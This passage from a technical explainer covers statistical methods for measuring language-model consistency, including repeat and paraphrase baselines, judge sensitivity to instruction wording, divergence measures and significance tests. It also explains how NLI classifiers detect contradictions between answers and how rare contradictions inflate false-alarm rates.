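For example, take a model that answers "Yes" 90% of the time under the original wording and 70% of the time under the paraphrase:

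| Answers compared | Calculation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) | 0.34 |
| Original, sent twice | 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) | 0.18 |
| Paraphrase, sent twice | 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) | 0.42 |

The repeat rates average 0.30, so the excess is 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04, and most of the uncorrected flip rate comes from random variation. The tester needs repeats of both wordings. Subtracting only the original's repeat rate would give 0.16, four times the actual excess, and subtracting only the paraphrase's would give −0.08, which would wrongly suggest that rewording made the model more consistent.

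The formula applies to pairs of answers, so it only roughly fits Hanna and Feng's repeat test, which counted questions where any of four answers differed.

The formula squares the change in probability, so small shifts produce a very small excess. A shift of 20 percentage points from one answer to the other produces an excess of 0.04, while a shift of 10 points produces 0.01. The expected excess is never negative, so shifts towards "Yes" on some questions don't cancel out shifts towards "No" on others, whereas in an accuracy score they can. An estimate from a limited number of answers can still fall slightly below zero by chance.

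Greedy decoding and sampling can rank the same shifts in opposite order. If an edit moves the probability of "Yes" from 51% to 49%, the greedy answer always flips, but the excess disagreement under sampling is only 0.0004. A move from 90% to 70% never flips the greedy answer but produces an excess of 0.04. The greedy flip rate measures how often edits change the model's top answer, while the excess under sampling measures how far they move the probabilities. Testers therefore can't directly compare results from different temperatures, even after subtracting the repeat baseline.

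One repeat of each wording is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of questions, but studying a single question takes many more repeats. Rudd and colleagues suggest running the whole evaluation at least ten times on fixed inputs to learn how much its scores normally vary. Another approach is to compare the most common answer to each wording. As Bellibatlu and colleagues describe it, *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated each evaluation fifty times and found that switching between equivalent instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. Like greedy decoding, comparing the most common answers treats a drop in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% as a complete change.

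### JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the correction to judges. Their benchmark has 880 items from collections that people had already labelled. Judges decided whether a statement was factually correct, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages and chose the better of two chatbot responses. Each item appeared unchanged under two instructions, such as to decide whether a statement was "factually correct" or whether it was "accurate". Each judge saw both instructions twice, and the tasks that compare two texts used both orders to control for position.

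The table shows how much less often a judge's verdicts agreed across the two instructions than on exact repeats. A value of 0.181 means agreement fell by 18.1 percentage points.

| Task | Judges included | Average cost | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat effects below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. They test against this threshold rather than zero because two different instructions will almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so a large enough study would always find an effect above zero. They chose the threshold after seeing the first judge's results, and the conclusions depend on it. At 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

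Seven of the 25 judges came from Alibaba, and models from one company often share training data and methods, so they may be sensitive to the same wording. The researchers therefore grouped the judges by company when estimating uncertainty, which made the standard errors, a measure of how much an average would vary by chance, 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. As a result, preference and relevance did not pass, although all four tasks would have passed if each judge had been treated as independent.

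The effect for coherence is large partly because its five-point scale offers more ways to disagree than a choice between two answers. Most of the disagreements were by only one point. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect fell from 0.181 to 0.074, though a different dividing line would have given a different figure. The other tasks have the reverse problem, because a judge's confidence in an answer can fall sharply without the answer changing.

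The averages exclude 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task because the judge agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of exact repeats. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that a noisy judge's agreement is already low and has little room to fall further, so random variation can hide its sensitivity to wording. In an early trial, a misconfigured setting lowered repeat agreement to 86.4% and hid the whole effect.

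The researchers acknowledge that selecting judges with high repeat agreement can change the average drop in agreement caused by rewording, because repeat agreement is one of the two numbers in the subtraction. Here the selection favoured the main finding. With all judges included, the average drop is 0.158 instead of 0.181 for coherence, and 0.039 instead of 0.034 for relevance. Low repeat agreement didn't always go with a small drop. Qwen3-14B repeated its coherence ratings only 78.0% of the time, yet rewording lowered its agreement by another 20.4 points, more than the average for the judges that remained. Reporting the results with and without the excluded judges, as the paper does, is safer than relying on the cut-off.

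One excluded result also shows that a repeat baseline cannot correct for every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 15.8 points on the relevance task, but the program failed to read 32.7% of its replies under one instruction and 12.2% under the other. The program counted each unreadable reply as a disagreement, so the format of the replies may account for much of the apparent loss.

The measured effect of changing the instruction also depends on the software around the model. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program for running models as agents, which sent fifty items at a time and offered no control over temperature. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and agreement between the two instructions fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points, although the judge had become less reliable on both measures.

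The study replaces an earlier version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review. The earlier benchmark's 75 items were written directly into its code, although the paper described them as coming from published benchmarks. When judges compared two texts, the correct option always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked both accurate and consistent. One factuality instruction asked whether a statement contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "Yes" and "No", so a judge that answered both versions of the instruction correctly counted as inconsistent. This produced nearly the same flip rate for every judge, which suggests that the test was at fault.

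While rebuilding the benchmark, the researchers found another error. The program had paired instructions with items in a regular pattern that revealed whether each statement was true. They found such errors by checking how well a simple rule could score without understanding the text. Neither people nor an independent model checked whether the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs ask for the same judgement, so differences in meaning could account for some of the remaining effect.

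### Paraphrases as a baseline

A repeat baseline shows whether an edit changes the answers at all. If the edit changes a particular detail, such as a patient's gender, the tester also needs to know whether the answers changed because of that detail or would have changed with any edit of similar size. To find out, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compare the edit with a plain paraphrase in *Compared to What?*.

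In a test on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The test excluded questions in which gender was medically relevant. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% might have looked like evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often, on 7.4% of questions after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant but small.

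The paraphrase must change about as much text as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens in a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore measured the share of tokens each gender swap changed and had a language model write a paraphrase that changed a similar share.

Yang and colleagues used the same method to re-examine MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset of patient descriptions. Its creators had concluded that changes of gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than human experts' decisions. Yang and colleagues tested four edits: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. They tested each edit with three yes/no questions, two Llama models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. The edit had a significantly larger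 effect than a paraphrase in only five tests, all of which involved colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase in any test.

Even those five results are less certain than they look. Adding colourful language often rewrote so much of a description that the paraphrasing model changed less text than intended, which made the edit look more powerful by comparison. Yang and colleagues point out that the shortfall was small for at least half of the colourful descriptions, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

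Using repeated runs of the original prompt as the baseline would have led to a different conclusion. When the researchers compared ten sampled answers to each version, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than random variation could explain. Twelve of those 14 passed none of the tests against paraphrases. Part of the drop may come from the change in method, since the first comparison used sampled answers and the paraphrase tests used probabilities and majority votes.

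A result no larger than the paraphrase baseline doesn't prove the edit has no effect. MedPerturb has only 100 patient descriptions, so moderate effects could go undetected, and any paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would have raised the baseline. The method can still detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers, 84 percentage points more than a paraphrase did.

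### Measuring shifts in probability

Flip rates also miss changes that leave the top answer in place. If an edit lowers the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 85%, the answer doesn't flip under greedy decoding, although "No" has become three times as likely. With access to the model's probabilities, a tester can measure such a shift directly. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from distribution P to distribution Q:

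$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The order matters: in the example, it is 0.07 from the original to the edited prompt and 0.10 in the other direction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

$$JSD(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

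It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answers. The table compares two shifts in the probability of "Yes":

| Shift | Flip under greedy decoding | Excess disagreement with sampling | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | No | 0.01 | 0.021 |
| 51% to 49% | Yes | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

The greedy flip rate detects the smaller shift but not the larger one. Excess disagreement ranks the two shifts correctly, but detecting an excess of 0.01 takes many sampled answers.

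In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the two divergences reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate rarely did. Some of this advantage arises because the simulations calculated the divergences from exact probabilities but the flips from random draws. The same difference exists in real tests if testers can see the probabilities.

A divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. A gender swap that always favoured one profession could have the same average divergence as a paraphrase that moved answers both ways at random. To test direction, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B thousands of biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. If the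 two professions were equally likely, that would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Qwen3-32B usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size didn't change its answer, so the flip rate showed almost none of this consistent gender bias.

These measures require token probabilities, which some services don't provide. They also work best for short, fixed answers, because the probabilities of the first token may not match what the model then writes. A tester without access to probabilities can estimate them by sampling each prompt repeatedly, but two small samples will usually differ even if the true probabilities are equal. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues used a permutation test. For each question, they pooled the ten answers to the original prompt with the ten answers to the edited prompt, divided them at random into two new groups and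 recalculated the divergence. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a divergence as large as the observed one.

### Confidence intervals and significance tests

A flip rate from a few hundred questions is an estimate, and another set of similar questions would give a somewhat different figure. Rudd and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of questions needed to estimate a rate m to within a margin ε, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

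$$n = \frac{z^2\, m(1-m)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If the flip rate is about 15%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 196 questions, and to within 1 percentage point about 4,900.

The formula assumes independent observations, but ten paraphrases of the same question are not independent because they share its topic and difficulty. Counting them as ten separate observations would make the estimate look too precise. The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, avoids this by treating each question as a unit:

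1. Draw questions at random from the test set until the sample is as large as the original. The same question can appear more than once.
2. Keep all of a question's answers together, including paraphrases and repeats.
3. Calculate the flip rate or excess disagreement for this sample.
4. Repeat the process a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Questions can also be related to each other. The 250 relevance items in *JudgeSense* came from only 50 topics, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also resampled whole topics and reached the same conclusions.

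When two edits use the same questions, the test should compare them question by question, because some questions flip easily under any edit. For outcomes with two possible values, such as flipped or not flipped, a tester can use McNemar's test. It ignores questions that flip under both edits or under neither, and compares b, the number that flip only under the first edit, with c, the number that flip only under the second:

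$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the MedQA comparison, the flip rates of 14.9% and 14.1% correspond to about 137 and 130 of the 919 questions. If 80 questions had flipped under both edits, b would be 57 and c would be 50, giving a value of 0.46, far below 3.84. For continuous measures such as divergences, Yang and colleagues use a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference per question is above zero. For ratings from 1 to 5, Rudd and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume equal steps between ratings.

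If none of the edits had an effect, about six of 120 tests at the 5% level would still be significant by chance. The simplest way to reduce these false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to groups of twelve tests, so the threshold for each test was about 0.4%. At that level, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 false alarms in 120 tests, so their five positive results are more than chance would suggest. All five concern the same edit and the same model, though, so they shouldn't be counted as five separate discoveries.

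Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme if the true effect were no larger than the threshold. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 5% divided by four, the next below 5% divided by three, and so on until one fails. The results from *JudgeSense*, tested against the cost of 0.02, work out as follows:

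| Task | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.0008 | 0.0125 | Passes |
| Factuality | 0.0076 | 0.0167 | Passes |
| Preference | 0.0416 | 0.0250 | Fails |
| Relevance | 0.1055 | Not reached | Fails |

The paper labels these p-values as already corrected, but they match the uncorrected values implied by its averages and standard errors. The preference result would be significant if it were the only test, but it is not significant after correction for four tests.

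A test may fail only because the study was too small. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would detect in 80% of attempts, or about 2.8 times the standard error. On factuality, for example, Gemma 4 31B had an estimated effect of 0.012, and its confidence interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.026. The study therefore doesn't show whether this judge is insensitive to wording or has an effect slightly above the 0.02 threshold.

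Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 36 of the 87 results they kept were smaller than their own minimum detectable effect, and they call these results uninformative. That label is too harsh for some of them, because a result can be smaller than the minimum detectable effect and still be significant if it exceeds about two standard errors. After a more lenient correction for multiple tests, 68 of the 87 results were significant, so at least 17 of the 36 must have been significant.

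## How a classifier decides that two answers contradict each other

Free-text answers have no option letters or fixed labels to compare, and comparing their wording gives misleading results. Suppose we ask a model several times where the 2024 Summer Olympics took place. "Paris" and "the French capital" share no words but mean the same thing. "Paris" and "France" differ in meaning, but both are correct. "In Paris" and "not in Paris" share most of their words but contradict each other.

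Contradiction classifiers compare meanings instead, usually by assigning one of the three NLI labels: entailment, neutral or contradiction.

### From two answers to a probability

If the two answers are "Paris" and "London", a typical classifier handles them as follows:

1. A program combines the question with each answer to form two statements: "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris" and "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in London".
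2. A cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and scores them instead of writing a reply, takes the Paris statement as the premise and the London statement as the hypothesis.
3. The cross-encoder returns one score, called a logit, for each of the three labels.
4. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. The program swaps the two statements and repeats steps 2 to 4.
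6. The program combines the results from both directions and compares the outcome with a threshold.

The first step matters because "London" on its own makes no claim, so it cannot contradict anything. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write these statements, using a collection of 11,000 examples. On test questions, 76.7% of its statements matched the reference word for word, and a manual check found that most of the others kept the meaning. Questions with a long context were harder. Any error at this stage carries through to the final score.

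The wording of the statements can make two compatible answers seem contradictory. "Albania borders Greece" and "Bulgaria borders Greece" are both true. But "The country that borders Greece is Albania" and "The country that borders Greece is Bulgaria" read as if only one of them could be true.

Many cross-encoders are versions of DeBERTa, a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it, trained further on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a cross-encoder trained on MNLI and four other NLI collections. Because a cross-encoder processes both statements together, it can compare "Paris" in one directly with "London" in the same position in the other.

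Softmax is the formula that language models use to turn token scores into probabilities, with the temperature set to 1. With made-up logits, the example gives these results:

| Premise and hypothesis | Logits (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | P(entailment) | P(neutral) | P(contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, then London | −1, 1, 3 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| London, then Paris | −1, 2, 2.5 | 0.018 | 0.371 | 0.611 |

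### Combining the two directions

If one statement contradicts another, the second should also contradict the first, but a classifier often gives a different probability when the two are swapped. The tester therefore needs a rule for combining the two probabilities. In the example, the lower contradiction probability is 0.611, the higher is 0.867 and the average is 0.739. With a threshold of 0.7, the pair is classed as a contradiction if the tester uses the average or the higher value, but not if the tester uses the lower one.

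Because entailment can hold in only one direction, checking both also helps to separate contradiction from mere differences in meaning:

| Answers | First to second | Second to first | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris / the French capital | Entailment | Entailment | Same meaning |
| Paris / France | Entailment | Neutral | Compatible, but "Paris" is more specific |
| Paris / London | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradictory |

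A tester who treats every pair without two-way entailment as inconsistent will count "Paris" and "France" as inconsistent. The annotation rules in *MultiCaption* (2026), a study of misleading image captions, avoid this by ruling out a contradiction if both captions could be true or if one only adds compatible information. Yotkova and colleagues similarly separate contradictory answers from partial answers and answers with extra material. They also have a category for correct alternatives, because two replies to "Name three cities in Europe" can list entirely different cities and both be right.

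Studies combine the two directions differently, depending on what they need. In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) checked whether a rewritten sentence kept the original's meaning. They used the lower of the two entailment probabilities and the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, so a problem in either direction counted against the rewrite. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) instead uses the higher entailment probability and penalizes contradiction only when there is some evidence of entailment. This rule is more lenient, since "Paris" and "France" could score as well as "Paris" and "the French capital".

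Yotkova and colleagues compare a model's answer with a reference answer. For each direction, they add the entailment probability to 0.30 times the neutral probability, and then take a weighted average of the two directions:

$$D = P_{\text{entailment}} + 0.30\,P_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \text{score} = 0.85\,D_{\text{reference}\to\text{answer}} + 0.15\,D_{\text{answer}\to\text{reference}}$$

With "Paris" as the reference, the answer "London" scores 0.06. In tests, the score ranked answers by correctness far better than measures of textual similarity did, but it doesn't measure contradiction. An answer with a 100% probability of being neutral in both directions scores 0.30, the same as one with a 30% probability of entailment and a 70% probability of contradiction. To count contradictions, a tester should keep the three probabilities separate.

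### Thresholds and calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the pairs it labels with 92% confidence, about 92% should have that label. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested an NLI model on 659 claims from FEVER, a collection of factual claims paired with evidence. The model was right 98.47% of the time when its confidence was above 0.99, but only about 68% of the time when its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95. On scientific claims, it was right 90.09% of the time when its confidence was above 0.99, so the same threshold doesn't guarantee the same reliability on different material.

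Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. The tester divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax, choosing the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. Park and Zubiaga got T = 4.96 for their dialogue data. That value lowers the contradiction probability for the example's logits of −1, 1 and 3 from 0.867 to 0.473. Contradiction remains the most probable label, but the pair no longer passes a threshold of 0.7, so the threshold needs to be chosen again after calibration.

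The best threshold also depends on the purpose. Park and Zubiaga set the threshold for their combined score at 0.50 when they used the rewritten sentences to search for evidence, and at 0.70 when they used them to check facts, where a change of meaning does more harm.

### What the training labels mean by "contradiction"

A classifier learns to recognize contradictions from examples that people labeled according to a convention. In SNLI, a 2015 dataset built from photo captions, annotators assumed that both sentences in a pair described the same event. Under this convention, "A man is playing the guitar" contradicts "A man is asleep", although in ordinary use the sentences could describe two different men.

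de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, had already argued for a looser definition than the one in logic. Under the strict definition, two sentences contradict each other only if no possible situation makes both true. Under theirs, it is enough that both are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" count as a contradiction, although each could have sold the other a boat. They also include conflicting reports, such as eyewitnesses describing a man jumping over a ticket barrier and leaked documents describing him walking in calmly. Both reports can exist, but the events they describe conflict.

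The definition still requires the two sentences to be about the same event, and deciding whether they are takes knowledge of the world. For example, a sentence that places President Kennedy's assassination in Texas contradicts one that places it in Washington, because he was assassinated only once. But two reports of attacks on Iraqi soldiers that give different days, places and death tolls probably describe two attacks, so they don't contradict each other.

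The assumption that two answers describe the same event usually holds when they answer the same factual question. It fails when the question has several correct answers, or when the answers concern different people or times. A contradiction label therefore means that a reader would probably find the answers incompatible if both were about the same thing, but it doesn't prove that they can't both be true.

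### Encoders and prompted language models

A tester can describe the three labels in a prompt and ask a general language model to choose one, instead of using a cross-encoder. The two approaches differ in accuracy, cost and the length of text they can handle.

Encoders do well on text like their training data but often do poorly on other text. *Privacy Washing* (2026) contrasts accuracy above 90% on general NLI benchmarks with 66.34% for a DeBERTa model on a task about statute law. In *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, Wu and Last (2025) used a DeBERTa model that correctly labeled 91.1% of the pairs they used from MNLI but 28.6% of those from the hardest part of ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool such models. Random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

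*LegalWiz* (2025) compares how well an encoder, a language model and a combination of the two find contradictions between legal passages. Recall is the share of real contradictions that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real contradictions.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 16.0% | 66.7% | 25.9% | 36.3% |
| Language model only | – | – | 46.9% | – |
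| Both combined | – | – | 70.9% | 89.5% |

The paper's description of the encoder as having high recall and low precision understates how poorly it performed. The paper's figures imply that about 17% of the pairs were contradictory and that the encoder also flagged about 70% of the compatible pairs, so it was no more likely to flag a real contradiction than a compatible pair. Language models have improved since that test, so their advantage on such material may now be larger.

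Encoders are much cheaper per comparison than prompted language models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that a million requests cost $7 to $11 with encoders and $463 to $2,702 with prompted language models. The best encoder also matched or beat the language models on accuracy. However, the task was sorting text into fixed categories, so the results indicate relative prices but not accuracy on contradictions. Encoders can still be expensive when there are many comparisons. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 passes, or 9,900 if the tester runs each pair in both directions.

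Language models can also read much longer texts than many encoders, which accept only about 512 tokens, roughly a page. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* works around this limit by splitting a source into chunks and comparing each claim with every chunk. It then subtracts the highest contradiction probability from the highest entailment probability, even if they come from different chunks.

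Prompted language models are also sensitive to the order of the pair. When researchers swapped the sentences in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), language models no longer labeled about a tenth of the contradictions they had identified as contradictions. People were less consistent in an earlier study of another collection. *When LLMs Annotate* (Panahi and Kelleher, 2026) tested six language models on Farsi text with eight prompts and found that the order of premise and hypothesis significantly affected the stability of the labels. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o were more stable and accurate than the open models. Swapping the pair and comparing both verdicts is therefore worthwhile with either kind of classifier.

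An encoder is most reliable when it is very confident, so a tester can use it for the clear cases and send the rest to a language model. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, the encoder handled 261 of the 659 FEVER claims at a confidence threshold of 0.99, which cut requests to the language model by about 40% without lowering overall accuracy. *Privacy Washing* likewise uses NLI only to select candidates and has several language models verify them.

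### Common errors

#### Shortcuts

Research from 2018 and 2019 showed that NLI models often relied on superficial clues. Annotators had tended to use words such as "not" and "nobody" when writing contradictions, so a model could guess many labels from the hypothesis alone. Models also tended to predict entailment when two sentences shared most of their words.

Newer language models seem less prone to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. *Math Natural Language Inference* replaced the premise in each of its 279 pairs with an unrelated mathematical truth. Four language models then correctly labelled essentially every pair neutral.

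Encoders still have trouble with small changes that alter a sentence's meaning. Wu and Last replaced single words with their opposites and had encoders label each pair of original and altered sentences in both orders. ModernBERT, a recent encoder, treated "It's not likely you'll forget that" and "It's not improbable you'll forget that" as entailing each other, although the added negation reverses the meaning. Wu and Last then checked 100 pairs that the encoders had labelled as mutual entailment. About 20% had the wrong label because of double negation, fixed phrases or words with several meanings. In many of the others, the label was right because the replacement had not really changed the meaning.

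#### Numbers, dates and missing context

Conflicting numbers accounted for 29.0% of the 131 real-world contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues collected, more than any other type of conflict, but only 8.8% of those in a development set from a textual entailment contest. A classifier can therefore do well on a benchmark with few numerical conflicts and still miss many in practice.

Different numbers don't always conflict. "Over 100" is compatible with 200, and a death toll of 28 "so far" is compatible with a later toll of 50. Such cases are hard to settle, though. De Marneffe and colleagues, for example, labelled a similar pair of reports as contradictory. Two different answers about who currently holds an office can also both have been correct when the model gave them, if the tester collected them months apart.

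Pronouns cause a related problem. "She was born in 1950" and "She was born in 1962" conflict only if they refer to the same woman. Park and Zubiaga found that 42.1% of the claims in the conversations they studied contained a pronoun, so they included the earlier turns when comparing a claim with its rewrite.

#### Human disagreement

Some pairs have no clear label. ChaosNLI, a dataset built to study this, has labels from 100 people for each pair. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) used it to select Gemma-4-31B-it as a judge from 13 language models, counting only pairs on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed. This tests the models fairly on clear cases but gives little information about borderline ones.

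Panahi and Kelleher found that the neutral label was the hardest and least stable for every model they tested. When a model disagreed with the benchmark, the benchmark's own label was often ambiguous or wrong. A classifier's measured error rate therefore includes some cases where people would also disagree.

#### Labels that don't fit together

A classifier can also contradict itself. If a premise entails a hypothesis, and the hypothesis contradicts a third sentence, then the premise must contradict that sentence too. Wu and Last tested this rule by using a hypothesis with one word replaced as the third sentence:

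- **Premise:** a passage about the Korean War, in which Japan became the chief local supplier for an army.
- **Hypothesis:** "Japan became the local supplier for Korea."
- **Altered hypothesis:** "Japan became the national supplier for Korea."

Encoders sometimes labelled a premise as entailing two hypotheses, but labelled the two hypotheses as contradicting each other. DeBERTa did this in 26.3% of the cases from MNLI, 14.7% from SNLI and 47.9% from the hardest part of ANLI. The three other encoders did it in 27.0% to 35.5% of the MNLI cases.

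As with conflicting answers, a violation doesn't show which label is wrong. In this example, the contradiction label is doubtful because a supplier can be both local and national. Some of the failures therefore come from replacements that weren't true opposites. Such failures matter most when a tester groups many answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, because the groups can then depend on which answers the tester compares first.

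### RECOM and mismatched answers

A simple way to detect false alarms is to give the classifier pairs of texts that cannot contradict each other because they are about different things. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They used BART-large-MNLI, an NLI model of the same generation as DeBERTa, to compare each sentence of an answer with each reply people had posted to the question. For a baseline, they paired each question's replies with an answer to a different question.

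| Answers | Average length in words | Contradiction | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 21.8% | 2.2% |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 23.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 34.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 35.9% | 3.6% |
| Mismatched (average) | – | 23.9% | 0.5% |

Nearly all the mismatched pairs should have been neutral, yet the classifier labelled 23.9% of them as contradictions. Two of the five models had slightly lower contradiction rates on their real answers. The entailment rate was more informative because it was four to seven times higher for real answers than for mismatched ones. Krishnappa and colleagues advise caution with the contradiction figures because the classifier's training data was very different from Reddit comments.

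The assumption that both answers describe the same event may explain part of the problem. One question asked which app or site people had been using just before Reddit, and a model replied, "I was on Facebook." A person's reply of "YouTube" would contradict that only if both answers described the same user. The two models with the shortest answers had the highest contradiction rates, perhaps because a brief answer commits to a single choice. They may also have had higher rates on mismatched pairs, which would not be visible in the table's average.

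The result also depends on what the tester compares. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, used the same classifier to compare whole answers with a summary of the replies. The contradiction rates were 4.3% for Mistral-7B and 5.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, about a fifth of the later figures. The paper concludes that models rarely conflict with human consensus, but without a mismatched baseline it is hard to tell how many of these contradictions were real.

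### When contradictions are rare

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms if real contradictions are rare enough. Suppose a tester compares 1,000 pairs of answers, of which 2% are contradictory, using a classifier that flags 90% of the contradictory pairs (its recall) and 5% of the compatible ones (its false-alarm rate). It would flag 18 contradictory pairs and 49 compatible ones, so about 73% of the flagged pairs would be false alarms.

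| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 20 | 18 |
| Compatible | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are correct, a precision of 27%. The resulting contradiction rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If half of the pairs were contradictory, the same classifier would have a precision of 95%. Precision on a benchmark with many contradictions is therefore a poor estimate of precision on ordinary answers.

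A stricter threshold can raise precision. If it lowered recall to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, the classifier would flag about 14 real contradictions and 10 compatible pairs. Precision would then be 59%, but the classifier would miss six contradictions instead of two.

A tester who needs only the overall rate can correct for the errors. Let π be the true contradiction rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The observed rate o includes the contradictions that the classifier catches and the compatible pairs that it wrongly flags:

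$$o = \pi r + (1-\pi)f$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{o - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate. The correction doesn't show which of the 67 flagged pairs are real contradictions, so anyone who needs to know still has to check each pair.

The formula needs accurate values of r and f, particularly when contradictions are rare. If the tester assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% but the actual rate is slightly different, the estimate changes considerably:

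| Actual false-alarm rate | Observed rate | Corrected rate, assuming 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 7.7% | 3.2% |

The best way to estimate the false-alarm rate and recall is to have people label a random sample of the same kind of answers. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 compatible pairs, according to the sample-size formula in the previous section. Recall is harder to measure when contradictions are rare. If only 2% of pairs are contradictory, people must label about 5,000 random pairs to find 100 contradictions.

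Correcting a contradiction rate with error rates measured on other material can produce impossible results. If a tester applied the 23.9% false-alarm rate from the mismatched pairs in *RECOM* to Mistral-7B's real answers and assumed a recall of 90%, the corrected contradiction rate would be −3%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B would give 18%, which looks plausible but rests on the same doubtful assumption. Sampling error can also push an estimate below zero when the true rate is very low.

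The correction is undefined when recall equals the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by zero. The encoder in *LegalWiz* is close to this point, with a recall of about 67% and an implied false-alarm rate of about 70%. It flags contradictory and non-contradictory pairs at nearly the same rate, so no adjustment can recover the true contradiction rate from its flags.

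## Contradiction among repeated answers to one question

A classifier labels one pair of answers at a time. Ten sampled answers to a question form 45 pairs, and the tester has to combine their labels into one score. Several methods exist, and they can give very different scores for the same answers.

### The contradiction rate

The simplest score is the contradiction rate, the share of compared pairs that the classifier labels as contradictory. For n answers to one question, it is

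$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i \text{ contradicts } a_j\right]$$

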